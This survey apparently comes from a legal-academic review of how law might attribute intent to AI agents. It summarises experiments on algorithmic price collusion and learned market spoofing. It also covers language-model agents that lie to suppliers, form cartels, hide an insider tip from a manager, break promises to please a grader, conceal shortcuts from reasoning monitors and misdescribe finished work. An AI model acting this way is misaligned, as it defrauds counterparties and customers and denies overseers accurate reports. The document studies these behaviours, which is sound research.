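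The trading agent's behavior could be just as ambiguous. It might stop placing decoys because it no longer needs them, or because the simulated market is unlike anything in its training. Investigators could narrow the possibilities by changing the market in many ways. If the agent is a language model, its written reasoning could provide further evidence.

Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, notes that intent is difficult to define in terms of a network's weights and biases, the numbers that training adjusts. She expects the legal test to be how a reasonable person could have interpreted a system's words instead. That test would help decide whether a customer was entitled to rely on a chatbot's promise, but not whether the chatbot meant to mislead.

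### Agents that learn without a model of the world

In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns which action tends to earn the most reward in each situation without learning to predict what the action will do. Once training ends, the agent in effect looks up what to do. A model-free trading agent might have learned that a large buy order is worth 9 units of reward in a certain kind of market, without separately representing the price move or other traders. This is a problem for Ashton's 2021 definitions of intent, which require an agent to predict results using its own causal model.

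*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) argues that these agents can have intent even though they don't plan. It compares them to people using System 1, the psychological label for fast, intuitive thinking. People do many things on purpose without planning them. The paper cites a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff that doesn't explicitly require a plan: a person intends a result if he wants it, believes his act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief.

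Duff's definition requires a belief about the result. An agent that has learned only that an order is worth 9 has something like a belief about reward, but it is not clear that it has one about prices or other traders.

The comparison with habits has a similar weakness. Ashton and Franklin draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that an intentional act requires a conscious intention, either one that starts the act or a relevant one formed earlier. An experienced driver who changes gear without thinking once decided to learn to drive, but the trading agent made no such decision. They also raise a possible objection from the defense of automatism, which has excused people for things they did in their sleep.

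A model-free agent could still pass the behavioral test. If its training included markets where the price rose without its help, it may have learned not to place a large order when the price would rise anyway. A court would then have to decide whether behaving as if it were aiming at the price move is enough to establish the agent's intent.

### Whether to punish the software

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) considers "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine does something that would be a crime and no identifiable person is criminally culpable. It starts with a simpler case, the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin each week in an online marketplace. The project bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police took it into custody. They later returned it to its creators with all its purchases except the Ecstasy.

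Abbott and Sarch offer three possible answers to the objection that software should not be punished because it has no guilty mind: respondeat superior, strict liability, and a definition of mens rea for AI itself. In Ashton's summary of the third, an AI system might be culpable if it has goals, gathers information, forms strategies, is aware of its legal duties and breaches them anyway. Punishment could mean censuring, deactivating or reprogramming the system. It might deter others and express society's condemnation of the harm.

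Abbott and Sarch nevertheless conclude that punishing AI is not justified. They argue that it could cause conceptual confusion and mislead people about what punishment means. It might also hurt innocent people connected with the system, and treating AI systems as criminals might encourage people to give them rights. Punishing AI would also require radical changes to the law. They think that modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, could provide much the same benefits.

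Prosecutors might still want to use the system's intent against a human being. But Ashton points out that a person can be an accessory only to a crime, and what an AI system does on its own is not legally a crime. He thinks a finding that the system had intent could still be useful evidence about the state of mind of the system's owner.

### Tracing the system's behavior back to people

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, want courts to use evidence about an AI system to assess the people behind it. They propose three observable features as proxies:

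- goal-directedness, for intent;
- predictive processing, for foresight;
- safety architecture, for the standard of care.

For the trading agent, a court might look at whether it places large orders only when a small order is waiting on the other side, how well it predicts other traders' reactions, and whether it has a filter that blocks decoy orders. The court would then trace how the system's behavior connects to its developer, any company that trained it further, its deployer and its user, and divide culpability among them. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable legal fiction" because the court looks through the system to the human choices behind it.

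The safety features are some evidence about the people behind the system, because somebody chose to include them or leave them out. But a missing filter suggests carelessness more than a plan to spoof. Goal-directedness is better evidence of purpose, but only of the software's purpose. A map showing that the developer trained the agent does not show that the developer wanted it to place decoy orders.

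### Five factors for treating conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay regard legal intent more as a tool for allocating responsibility than as a description of anyone's mind. They list five factors that would help courts decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional.

| Factor | Applied to the trading agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Strong: the trader asked only for profit, and the agent developed the decoy strategy |
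| Goal persistence | Strong if the agent finds another way to mislead the market when the exchange limits large orders |
| Inducement of reliance | Mixed: decoys work because other traders rely on them, but nobody designed the agent to win their trust |
| Opacity | Strong if even the developer cannot explain why training produced the strategy |
| Deployment context | Strong: finance is one of the high-risk fields the authors name |

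Of the factors listed, only autonomy and persistence have much to do with what the agent was trying to achieve. Opacity is the oddest factor, because an agent that nobody understands is no more likely to have meant to deceive. Gervais and Nay include it because victims may otherwise be unable to prove anything, and they suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences against a defendant who controls a system but cannot explain it. That may be a good reason to change the rules of proof.

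They also ran two experiments. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a web server despite missing files, permission errors and other failures. It often changed its method, and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software license, the agents used tactics that their instructions had not mentioned, such as inventing budget limits. The negotiations are useful evidence that a firm should expect some bluffing from an agent it tells to get the best price. They are weaker evidence of what any particular agent intended, because the experiments did not test whether the agents would have stopped bluffing if guaranteed a good price.

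Gervais and Nay do not want courts to attribute criminal intent to AI systems. Under their approach, the same conduct could count as intentional in a civil claim for damages but not in a prosecution. For criminal cases, they suggest asking whether people were reckless in deploying the system, or creating endangerment offenses that punish unjustified risks. The CFTC interprets spoofing as requiring more than recklessness, so their approach would not close that part of the intent gap.

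### Blame without fault

Diamantis proposes treating an AI agent's apparent purpose as the firm's intent. This risks blaming a firm when nobody was at fault. Gervais and Nay reply that the law already uses similar fictions for companies. Mukherjee and Chang cite a much older precedent from Roman law, which let a slave do business with property his master allowed him to manage. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but for other deals connected with that property he was liable only up to its value.

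The comparison with companies is weaker than it first appears, because New York Central's traffic managers did intend to give illegal discounts, and the only legal fiction was treating their intent as the railroad's. For the trading agent, a court would also need to treat the software's apparent purpose as intent, which is a second fiction. The Roman rule is a better precedent for making a firm pay for what its agent does than for convicting the firm of a crime, since the master's liability for deals he had not ordered was financial and limited.

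Mukherjee and Chang could answer that their fiction always leads back to human choices, so nobody is blamed merely for what a machine did. But if the court finds that everyone behind the trading agent was careful, it has nobody to blame, and the intent gap remains.

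## Experiments and field data on pricing and trading algorithms

Theories of machine intent matter in practice only if software does harmful things that nobody asked for. Economists and computer scientists have mostly looked for such behavior by running learning programs in simulated markets with profit as their only objective. The pricing experiments test for tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. The trading experiments test for similar restraint among traders, or for market manipulation.

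### Two sellers that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known pricing experiment. It simulated two sellers of competing products, each with its own pricing program. In every period, each program chose one of 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each program remembered only the two sellers' prices from the previous period.

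The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices and a column for each of its own 15 prices. Each cell held an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that column's price after that row's pair of prices. After each period, the program updated the cell for the price it had just charged, using the profit it had earned and the highest estimate in the row for the new pair of prices. It chose prices at random at first and increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

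Calvano and colleagues measured the result with a profit gain:

gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means that the sellers earn what they would if they competed in a single period. A gain of 1 means that they earn as much as one owner of both products would. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later used the same market with sales multiplied by 100. On their scale, each seller earns 22.29 at the competitive price of 1.47 and 33.75 at the monopoly price of 1.92. If each seller earned 32.03, the gain would be:

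(32.03 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 9.74 / 11.46 = 0.85

The Q-learning programs' average gain was also 0.85 across the 1,000 sessions of the main experiment. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when Calvano and colleagues varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and to 0.56 with four.

### What happened after a price cut

High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. Many economists call it collusion only when sellers keep prices high by rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. To test for punishment, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs' pricing had stabilized, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and watched how the other responded.

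In many sessions, both programs had settled on a price of 1.78. When one was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the first cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut lost 3% to 4% of its long-run profit on average, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable. After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next period, which would be unlikely if they were merely drifting back to the price they had settled on.

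Calvano and colleagues also tested programs that the threat of punishment would not deter. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish anyone, and they priced almost competitively. So did programs that gave little weight to future profits. When a profit one period away was worth only 35% of a profit today, instead of 95%, the gain fell to 0.16.

### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning programs with language models, which need no training in a particular market. They told each model its production cost, gave it prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, and let it leave notes for its next turn. They instructed it in everyday language to maximize long-run profit but did not tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was also a computer. The two models could not exchange messages. Each run lasted 300 periods.

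Fish and colleagues tested two prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4, with 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the main goal and told the model not to undermine it. The other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The profit-focused prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, the models given this prompt always answered that undercutting a competitor typically sells more, although their prompt didn't say so.

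The latest version of the study, from August 2026, adds a rerun of the profit-focused prompt with GPT-5.2, which was released two years after the first experiments.

| Two sellers using | Average profit | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 32.03 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, with the same reminder and told to prefer earlier profits | 28.25 | 0.52 |
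| GPT-5.2, with the profit-focused prompt | 27.19 | 0.43 |

The newer model still priced well above the competitive level. Its median profit was 29.19, a gain of 0.60, so some poor runs pulled the average below that.

The models' notes offer some explanation. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To find out whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. The model raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount.

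The evidence that language models punish price cuts is weaker. With the profit-focused prompt, when one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's price in the next period was only about 1 cent lower. This response is much milder than the 13% cut in the Q-learning experiment, and a seller might well tolerate it.

### Prompts that ask for efficiency, and prompts that forbid collusion

Businesses are more likely to ask an agent for efficiency than for high prices. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) used Google's Gemini to compare the effects of two prompts on a pair of simulated firms, each deciding how much of two products to make. One prompt told the agents to maximize profit through efficient decisions, and the other told them to dominate the market and outperform their competitor. With the efficiency prompt, the firms had split the market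 after two rounds, each dominating one product, while the aggressive prompt led to only a partial split, which took five rounds. An earlier experiment, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), also found that language models divided up a market with several products.

Jain and Kiran's result is suggestive at best. Each test lasted ten rounds, so chance could explain a difference of three. Firms may also specialize without colluding if each is better at making one of the products. The efficiency prompt still included a profit goal, so the test does not show what an agent would do if a firm asked for efficiency alone.

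A direct instruction not to collude may have a much larger effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), identical agents that valued future profits kept prices above the competitive level, but agents with an anti-collusion prompt charged about $1.03 to $1.05, close to cost and below the competitive benchmark. Pairing different kinds of agents also weakened collusion. But Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction and that regulators may be unable to verify one.

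### Traders that learned to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, looked for collusion in a simulated financial market where several speculators had private information about an asset's value. A large order moves the price and reveals some of what the trader knows, so the speculators would earn most as a group if they all traded cautiously, but each could gain by trading a little more than the others.

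Dou and colleagues had reinforcement-learning programs act as the speculators, and the programs kept their profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent". Some traded cautiously until a price movement suggested that another trader had not, then traded aggressively. Others shared a learning bias that made them stop trading aggressively after a few bad results, perhaps due to chance. The first behavior resembles the punishment of price cuts in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, while the second keeps profits high without any threat.

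Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the Wharton paper's vocabulary. He counted 322 uses of "collusion" and related words and asked how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair point about legal language, since a prosecutor could not use the economists' definition to prove a conspiracy. But it does not refute the simulation's finding that the programs' restraint made the market less competitive and less efficient.

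### Learning to manipulate a market

High prices or cautious trading may be lawful, but market manipulation is an offense if someone intends it. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested whether a program could discover manipulation that its builder hadn't planned. The simulated market had 900 ordinary traders, who based their trades partly on their view of a stock's value and partly on recent price trends. The program could buy or sell one share, or do nothing, at each of 800 moments.

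The program was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidate solutions. Mizuta started with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions, kept those that earned most, and mixed and altered the rest. After 1,500 generations, the best list began with heavy buying, which pushed the price up. Trend-following traders then pushed it further, and the program sold to them at the higher price.

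Mizuta repeated the search using backtesting, a common way to test trading strategies on past prices, which do not react to the program's orders. This time the program mostly bought when the stock was cheap. It could not learn to move prices because its orders had no effect on them. A developer's choice of training method may therefore determine whether a program can learn manipulation.

The experiment shows only that this can happen. Mizuta ran the full search once, and it produced a fixed list of trades suited to one sequence of events, not a strategy anyone could use in another market.

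Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, studied a case closer to the trading agent that places decoy orders. His market included ten fast traders that predicted prices from the orders waiting on the exchange, so they were easy to mislead. He first wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its records to train a detector, which scored sequences of 20 actions from 0 (normal) to 1 (spoofing). He then added a Q-learning trader rewarded only for profit. It could buy, sell, place waiting orders slightly below the market price, cancel them or move them.

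| Trading program | Average detector score | Average profit | Average result for the fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program with fixed rules | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learner that could not place or cancel waiting orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Spoofing program with fixed rules | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learner with all the actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learner whose reward fell as its detector score rose | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |

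The unrestricted learner learned to spoof without any encouragement. Byrd then trained a version that got less credit for its profit the more its behavior looked like spoofing. With a detector score of 0.755, for example, a $100 profit would count as $24.50. This version earned about a third as much as the unrestricted learner, but far more than the honest program.

Byrd concludes that the guided learner made good profits without learning to spoof. His figures leave some doubt, because the learner still cost the fast traders about fifty times as much as the honest program did. It may have found a milder way to mislead them that the detector, trained on one kind of spoofing, did not recognize. Byrd acknowledges that the method can prevent only behavior the detector recognizes.

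The experiment also made spoofing fairly easy for the agent to discover. Byrd had chosen a short list of actions that included every step of spoofing, and he had already confirmed that it would be profitable in this market. A trading firm's agent would face a harder search, although exchanges do let traders place, move and cancel orders.

### Gas stations and online shops

Field data can show whether prices rise outside the laboratory, but researchers rarely know which firms use which software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarizes a study of German gas stations that the two economists wrote with Stephanie Assad and Lei Xu. Pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017, but the researchers had no list of buyers, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in measures such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it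 responded to a rival.

Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. The rise was 28% in a 2020 draft of the study. Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. This makes it less likely that better pricing alone explains the rise, since a monopolist would have benefited from that too. The increase also took about a year to appear, which is consistent with programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

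The study is the best evidence that the behavior seen in simulations also occurs in real markets. Its main weakness is that the economists could not see the software or the owners' instructions. Some stations may have bought the same product, and it may have been designed to avoid price wars. The economists cannot tell from the margins alone whether the software learned its strategy or a person chose it.

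Musolff (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, found that sellers on an online marketplace cut their prices by 16.93% when they started using automatic pricing tools, and that market prices fell by 9.67%. The companies that supply these tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to get competitors to raise theirs, and Musolff found that these strategies worked. His model suggests that as such tools spread, prices fall at first and later rise, in some cases to the monopoly level.

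Musolff's findings on sellers are weak evidence that algorithms learn to collude unprompted, because people designed the sellers' resetting strategies. Those people intended to raise prices, though they may not have agreed on anything with a competitor.

More recent data are broader but provide less evidence about the cause. Fish and colleagues cite Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Better forecasts of what customers will pay could explain the faster growth. Several airlines and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace now use generative AI in pricing, so researchers may soon be able to study language models in real markets.

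### Objections to the simulations

Q-learning is extremely slow. At typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise long before the programs finished learning, and that firms can train software before using it. But training helps less than one might expect, because the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 when the researchers paired trained programs with new opponents. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The objection about speed applies much less to language models, which reached high prices within 300 periods without special training.

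Critics also point out that the markets are simple. Most experiments have steady demand and two sellers with full knowledge of each other's prices. Both teams tried harder conditions, including random changes in demand and sellers with unequal products, and prices stayed above the competitive level. But when a competitor entered and left at random, the Q-learning programs' gain fell below 0.60 and price cuts were often profitable. Real retailers also choose their own software and prompts. When Fish and colleagues set the two prompts against each other, the agent with the reminder about lower prices earned more than its profit-focused rival. A firm that noticed this would have a reason to switch to that prompt, which could bring prices down.

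The most fundamental objection is that the programs may charge high prices because they failed to explore lower ones, and observers may mistake this poor learning for strategy. Some earlier experiments support this. In one, Q-learning programs with no memory kept prices even higher than programs that could punish each other. Calvano and colleagues anticipated the objection by forcing price cuts and testing memoryless programs. They also calculated that in about half the sessions neither program could have done better against the other's final strategy, and that the average shortfall was only 0.2%. This evidence convincingly answers the objection for their experiment, but not for every other one, and Dou and colleagues found that biased learning alone can sustain high profits.

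High prices are likely to last longer when a program is strategic than when it is merely bad at learning, because a firm should eventually replace software that misses easy profits. Until then, customers pay the same either way. In *AI and collusion* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the research and found no overall consensus.

### Harm without an offense

High prices are generally lawful if competitors have not agreed on them, so the pricing studies show harm to customers but not an offense. Even when an algorithm punishes a competitor's price cut, it does so by lowering its own price, which is ordinary competition when a person does it. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that prices can rise even without tacit collusion, when a single firm adopts a better pricing algorithm than its competitors.

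Like the trader's instruction to maximize profit, the profit-focused prompt would be poor evidence of a guilty mind. A seller who used it might also have asked the model beforehand whether it would collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT this, it answered that it would not. A software supplier could be in a weaker position if it served both sellers, tested several prompts and chose the one that raised their combined profits, because a court could examine that deliberate choice.

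Competition authorities have some options that do not depend on intent. The CMA says that UK law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between businesses, but that the CMA can also investigate a whole market and remedy coordination without proving that the businesses reached any understanding. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulated version of its industry. Forcing a price cut in the simulation would show how the software responds to competitors, but not whether a manager knew about that behavior.

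The trading experiments raise a different problem. Byrd's learner placed and cancelled orders in the pattern that spoofing law forbids, and other traders lost money, so only the intent is in doubt. The program's inputs included whether it held stock, whether it had orders waiting and whether prices were favorable. It had no information about what other traders believed, so it would be hard to show that it meant to deceive them. Byrd knew that spoofing was possible because he was studying it, but a trading firm that used the same design might not know.

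Because these studies are public, a firm that gives a learning agent profit as its only goal will find it harder to argue that manipulation was unforeseeable. That could help prove negligence, or recklessness if someone at the firm knew of the risk and ignored it. Under the CFTC's interpretation, however, neither is enough to establish spoofing.

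## Experiments on fraud and deception by language model agents

Programs that only set prices or place orders can mislead people through the market, but fraud usually involves telling somebody something false. Language models can write to customers, suppliers and managers, and many write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can therefore compare an agent's messages with the information it had at the time, and sometimes with its written reasoning.

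### An insider tip and a false report

The best-known early experiment is *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as an autonomous stock trader at a fictional firm. GPT-4's manager wrote that the firm was struggling and needed better results, and then a trader elsewhere tipped it off about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but in most runs it bought the shares anyway. It consistently hid the tip when it explained the trade to its manager, though nobody had told it to make the trade or hide the tip. Misconduct became less common when the researchers reduced the pressure or gave firmer instructions against it.

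The false report matters more to the intent gap than the trade does. A manager who reads a plausible explanation has no reason to suspect insider trading, so he neither knows about it nor deliberately avoids finding out. If an agent hides its misconduct from its own firm, the trades can continue without anyone there having a guilty state of mind.

The researchers gave GPT-4 a direct opportunity for misconduct in a short scenario built around one decision. In more recent tests, an agent runs a business for months of simulated time and would have to come up with any misconduct by itself.

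### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is the best documented of these tests. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It finds wholesalers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and handles complaints, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The goal in its instructions does not call for lying: "Your primary goal is to maximize profits and your bank account balance". The instructions add that only its final balance will count.

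Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it can draw on at that moment) or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the figure up on purpose.

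In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discounted price it had requested but failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. A memory error would be unlikely to lower every price on a long list by almost the same proportion.

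The agents also treated customers badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that earlier Claude models lied about paying refunds. Opus 5.5 refused to pay refunds, which may break a contract but is not a false statement. GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. A broken promise is fraud only if whoever made it never meant to keep it, and the sale alone does not prove that.

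OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, yet it had the highest average balance, $15,515, compared with $9,235 for Opus 5.5. AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that Chinese models also deceive, describing a case in which agents using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities.

### Price agreements by email

In a competitive version of the test, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. They can therefore reach an agreement in words, whereas the pricing programs in earlier experiments could only respond to each other's prices.

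*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Dmytro Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian account of reporting by TechCrunch, describes a minimum-price agreement among three agents, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it to management because it considered the price cut competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty.

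Human managers who made this deal could be guilty of price-fixing even if one of them cheated, because the agreement itself is the offense. The agents' emails would be good evidence of that agreement. Roger Alford warned about cartels without human involvement, and the simulation produced one. But a prosecutor would still need a person who knew about the deal. A real manager who read Sol's complaint would have learned of the price floor and could have been that person. In the test, management answered every message by saying it might or might not act, and it never intervened.

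Price-fixing varied considerably between models:

- Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised bottled water to $3, according to Futurism, and wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"
- Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors, though Andon Labs found that it was well aware of what it was doing.
- Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, as Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports.
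- Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its competitive games.
- Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part.

Opus 5.5 came from the same company as Opus 5 only a couple of months later, so telling a capable model to maximize profit does not inevitably lead to collusion. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act and then moved toward it anyway. Such a record would be damning in a human manager's notes, and it would also weaken a defense that the agent had never encountered the relevant law, as in Peterson and Nolette's example of a trading agent trained on an outdated statute.

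### From a lie to the elements of fraud

Fraud generally requires that someone make a false statement, know that it is false, and make it in order to gain something. A victim who sues must usually also prove that she relied on the statement, but prosecutors do not have to prove reliance for wire fraud.

| Element | Opus 5.5's invented soda price | GPT-4's report to its manager |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Supported: it paid $1.35 and wrote $1.00 | Supported: it hid the real reason for the trade |
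| Awareness | Supported, if text in a context window counts as knowledge | Supported, on the same condition |
| Purpose of gain | Likely, because a lower cost served its goal, but not tested directly | Uncertain: it may have been protecting profits or avoiding blame |
| Reliance | A simulated supplier matched the price | Assumed, as the manager was simulated |

The evidence of awareness is stronger than in many human cases. Investigators can rarely prove which invoice a buyer had in mind when he wrote an email, but they can establish exactly what text a model had available. They cannot be sure that the model used all of that text, but the uniform discount of about 21% is better evidence that Opus 5.5 used the true prices, because it could not have calculated the false ones without them.

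The agent's purpose is easy to infer but harder to prove. Researchers could test it by rerunning the simulation from just before the soda email, with the new supplier offering $1.00 at the start. If the agent no longer invented quotes, that would be evidence that it had lied to get that price. Ward and colleagues propose formal tests along these lines. Without such a comparison, it is also unclear whether the supplier would have charged $1.00 anyway.

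The price a buyer currently pays is a fact, and a seller may reasonably rely on it. This weakens the argument a defense lawyer might make that the soda email was ordinary bargaining, in which people bluff about how much they are willing to pay. Opus 5.5's emails are closer to fraud than the invented budget limits in Gervais and Nay's negotiations, because a budget is partly a choice that the buyer can change.

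### Lying for the grader

An agent that lies may be serving the company that deployed it, the developer that trained it, or neither. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to pursue high scores instead of what its developer wanted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training.

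The researchers trained two copies of each model version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed that tool to complete its coding task.

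| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version changed its behavior far more depending on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, had a similar result. In tests of coding style, the models also increasingly favored the grader's preferences over users', while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

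Højmark and colleagues provide better evidence of purpose than the vending-machine tests, because they changed what the model believed would earn a reward and observed whether it still broke its promise. But the reward was a high score, not money for an employer. A firm might therefore argue that its agent lied only to get a high score, which would not meet the benefit requirement of respondeat superior. This argument would often be weak, since a salesman who lies to earn his commission also makes a sale for his employer.

 

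These results are limited evidence about products. OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, the documents gave them false beliefs, and the increase was smaller and less consistent on some of the coding tests. A deployed agent may have no grader, but it may still behave as if it had one or treat a monitoring system as one. Its honesty could then depend on whether it believes anyone is checking.

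### Reading an agent's reasoning in court

One late version of o3 decided to make the promise to its supervisor and then use the tool anyway, and wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." Højmark and colleagues chose this example by hand, so it does not indicate how common such reasoning is. It would still be powerful evidence in a single case, because the model planned to break the promise before making it, which distinguishes a fraudulent promise from one abandoned later. Similarly, if a trading agent wrote before placing an order that it planned to cancel it, that record would be useful evidence in a spoofing case.

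A model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence when it doesn't mention an intention than when it does. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on beliefs it never writes down, and that its written reasoning often does not correspond clearly to its final action. In their tests, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, therefore, the model took such an action without writing about the grader.

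Training can widen that difference by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

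A court should therefore give much more weight to a confession in an agent's log than to the absence of one. Suppose the futures firm's agent writes that it is placing a large order "to manage inventory" and cancels the order as soon as someone trades against it. That explanation is weak evidence of innocence if the developer's training discouraged the model from mentioning manipulation. The court would need the training records to find that out, and it would learn more from the orders themselves, as the jury did in Michael Coscia's case.

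An agent's description of its finished work needs the same caution. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes initially thinking that automated graders had wrongly accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating on coding tasks, because the model's explanations sounded honest. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had described its solutions using numbers that differed materially from those in its code.

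### Simulated victims and recognizable tests

Nobody lost money in any of these experiments. A person who invents a competing offer in a business game has not defrauded anyone, and a model that treats the simulation as a game might behave differently with real suppliers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* introduces a test in which agents run real online businesses and compete for profit. The businesses are tiny so far, and one, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. But its customers are real, so a false statement to one of them could have legal consequences.

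The instructions also vary in how strongly they push agents toward misconduct. Telling an agent to maximize profit is ordinary business practice, but judging it only on its bank balance ignores everything else a company would normally care about. Some competitive tests go further. *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company's work, quotes a prompt for Claude Mythos Preview that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Misconduct under such a threat is weaker evidence of what an agent would do for a normal employer. After a British government institute found deception by AI agents, OpenAI raised a broader objection, telling Scientific American that the tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use".

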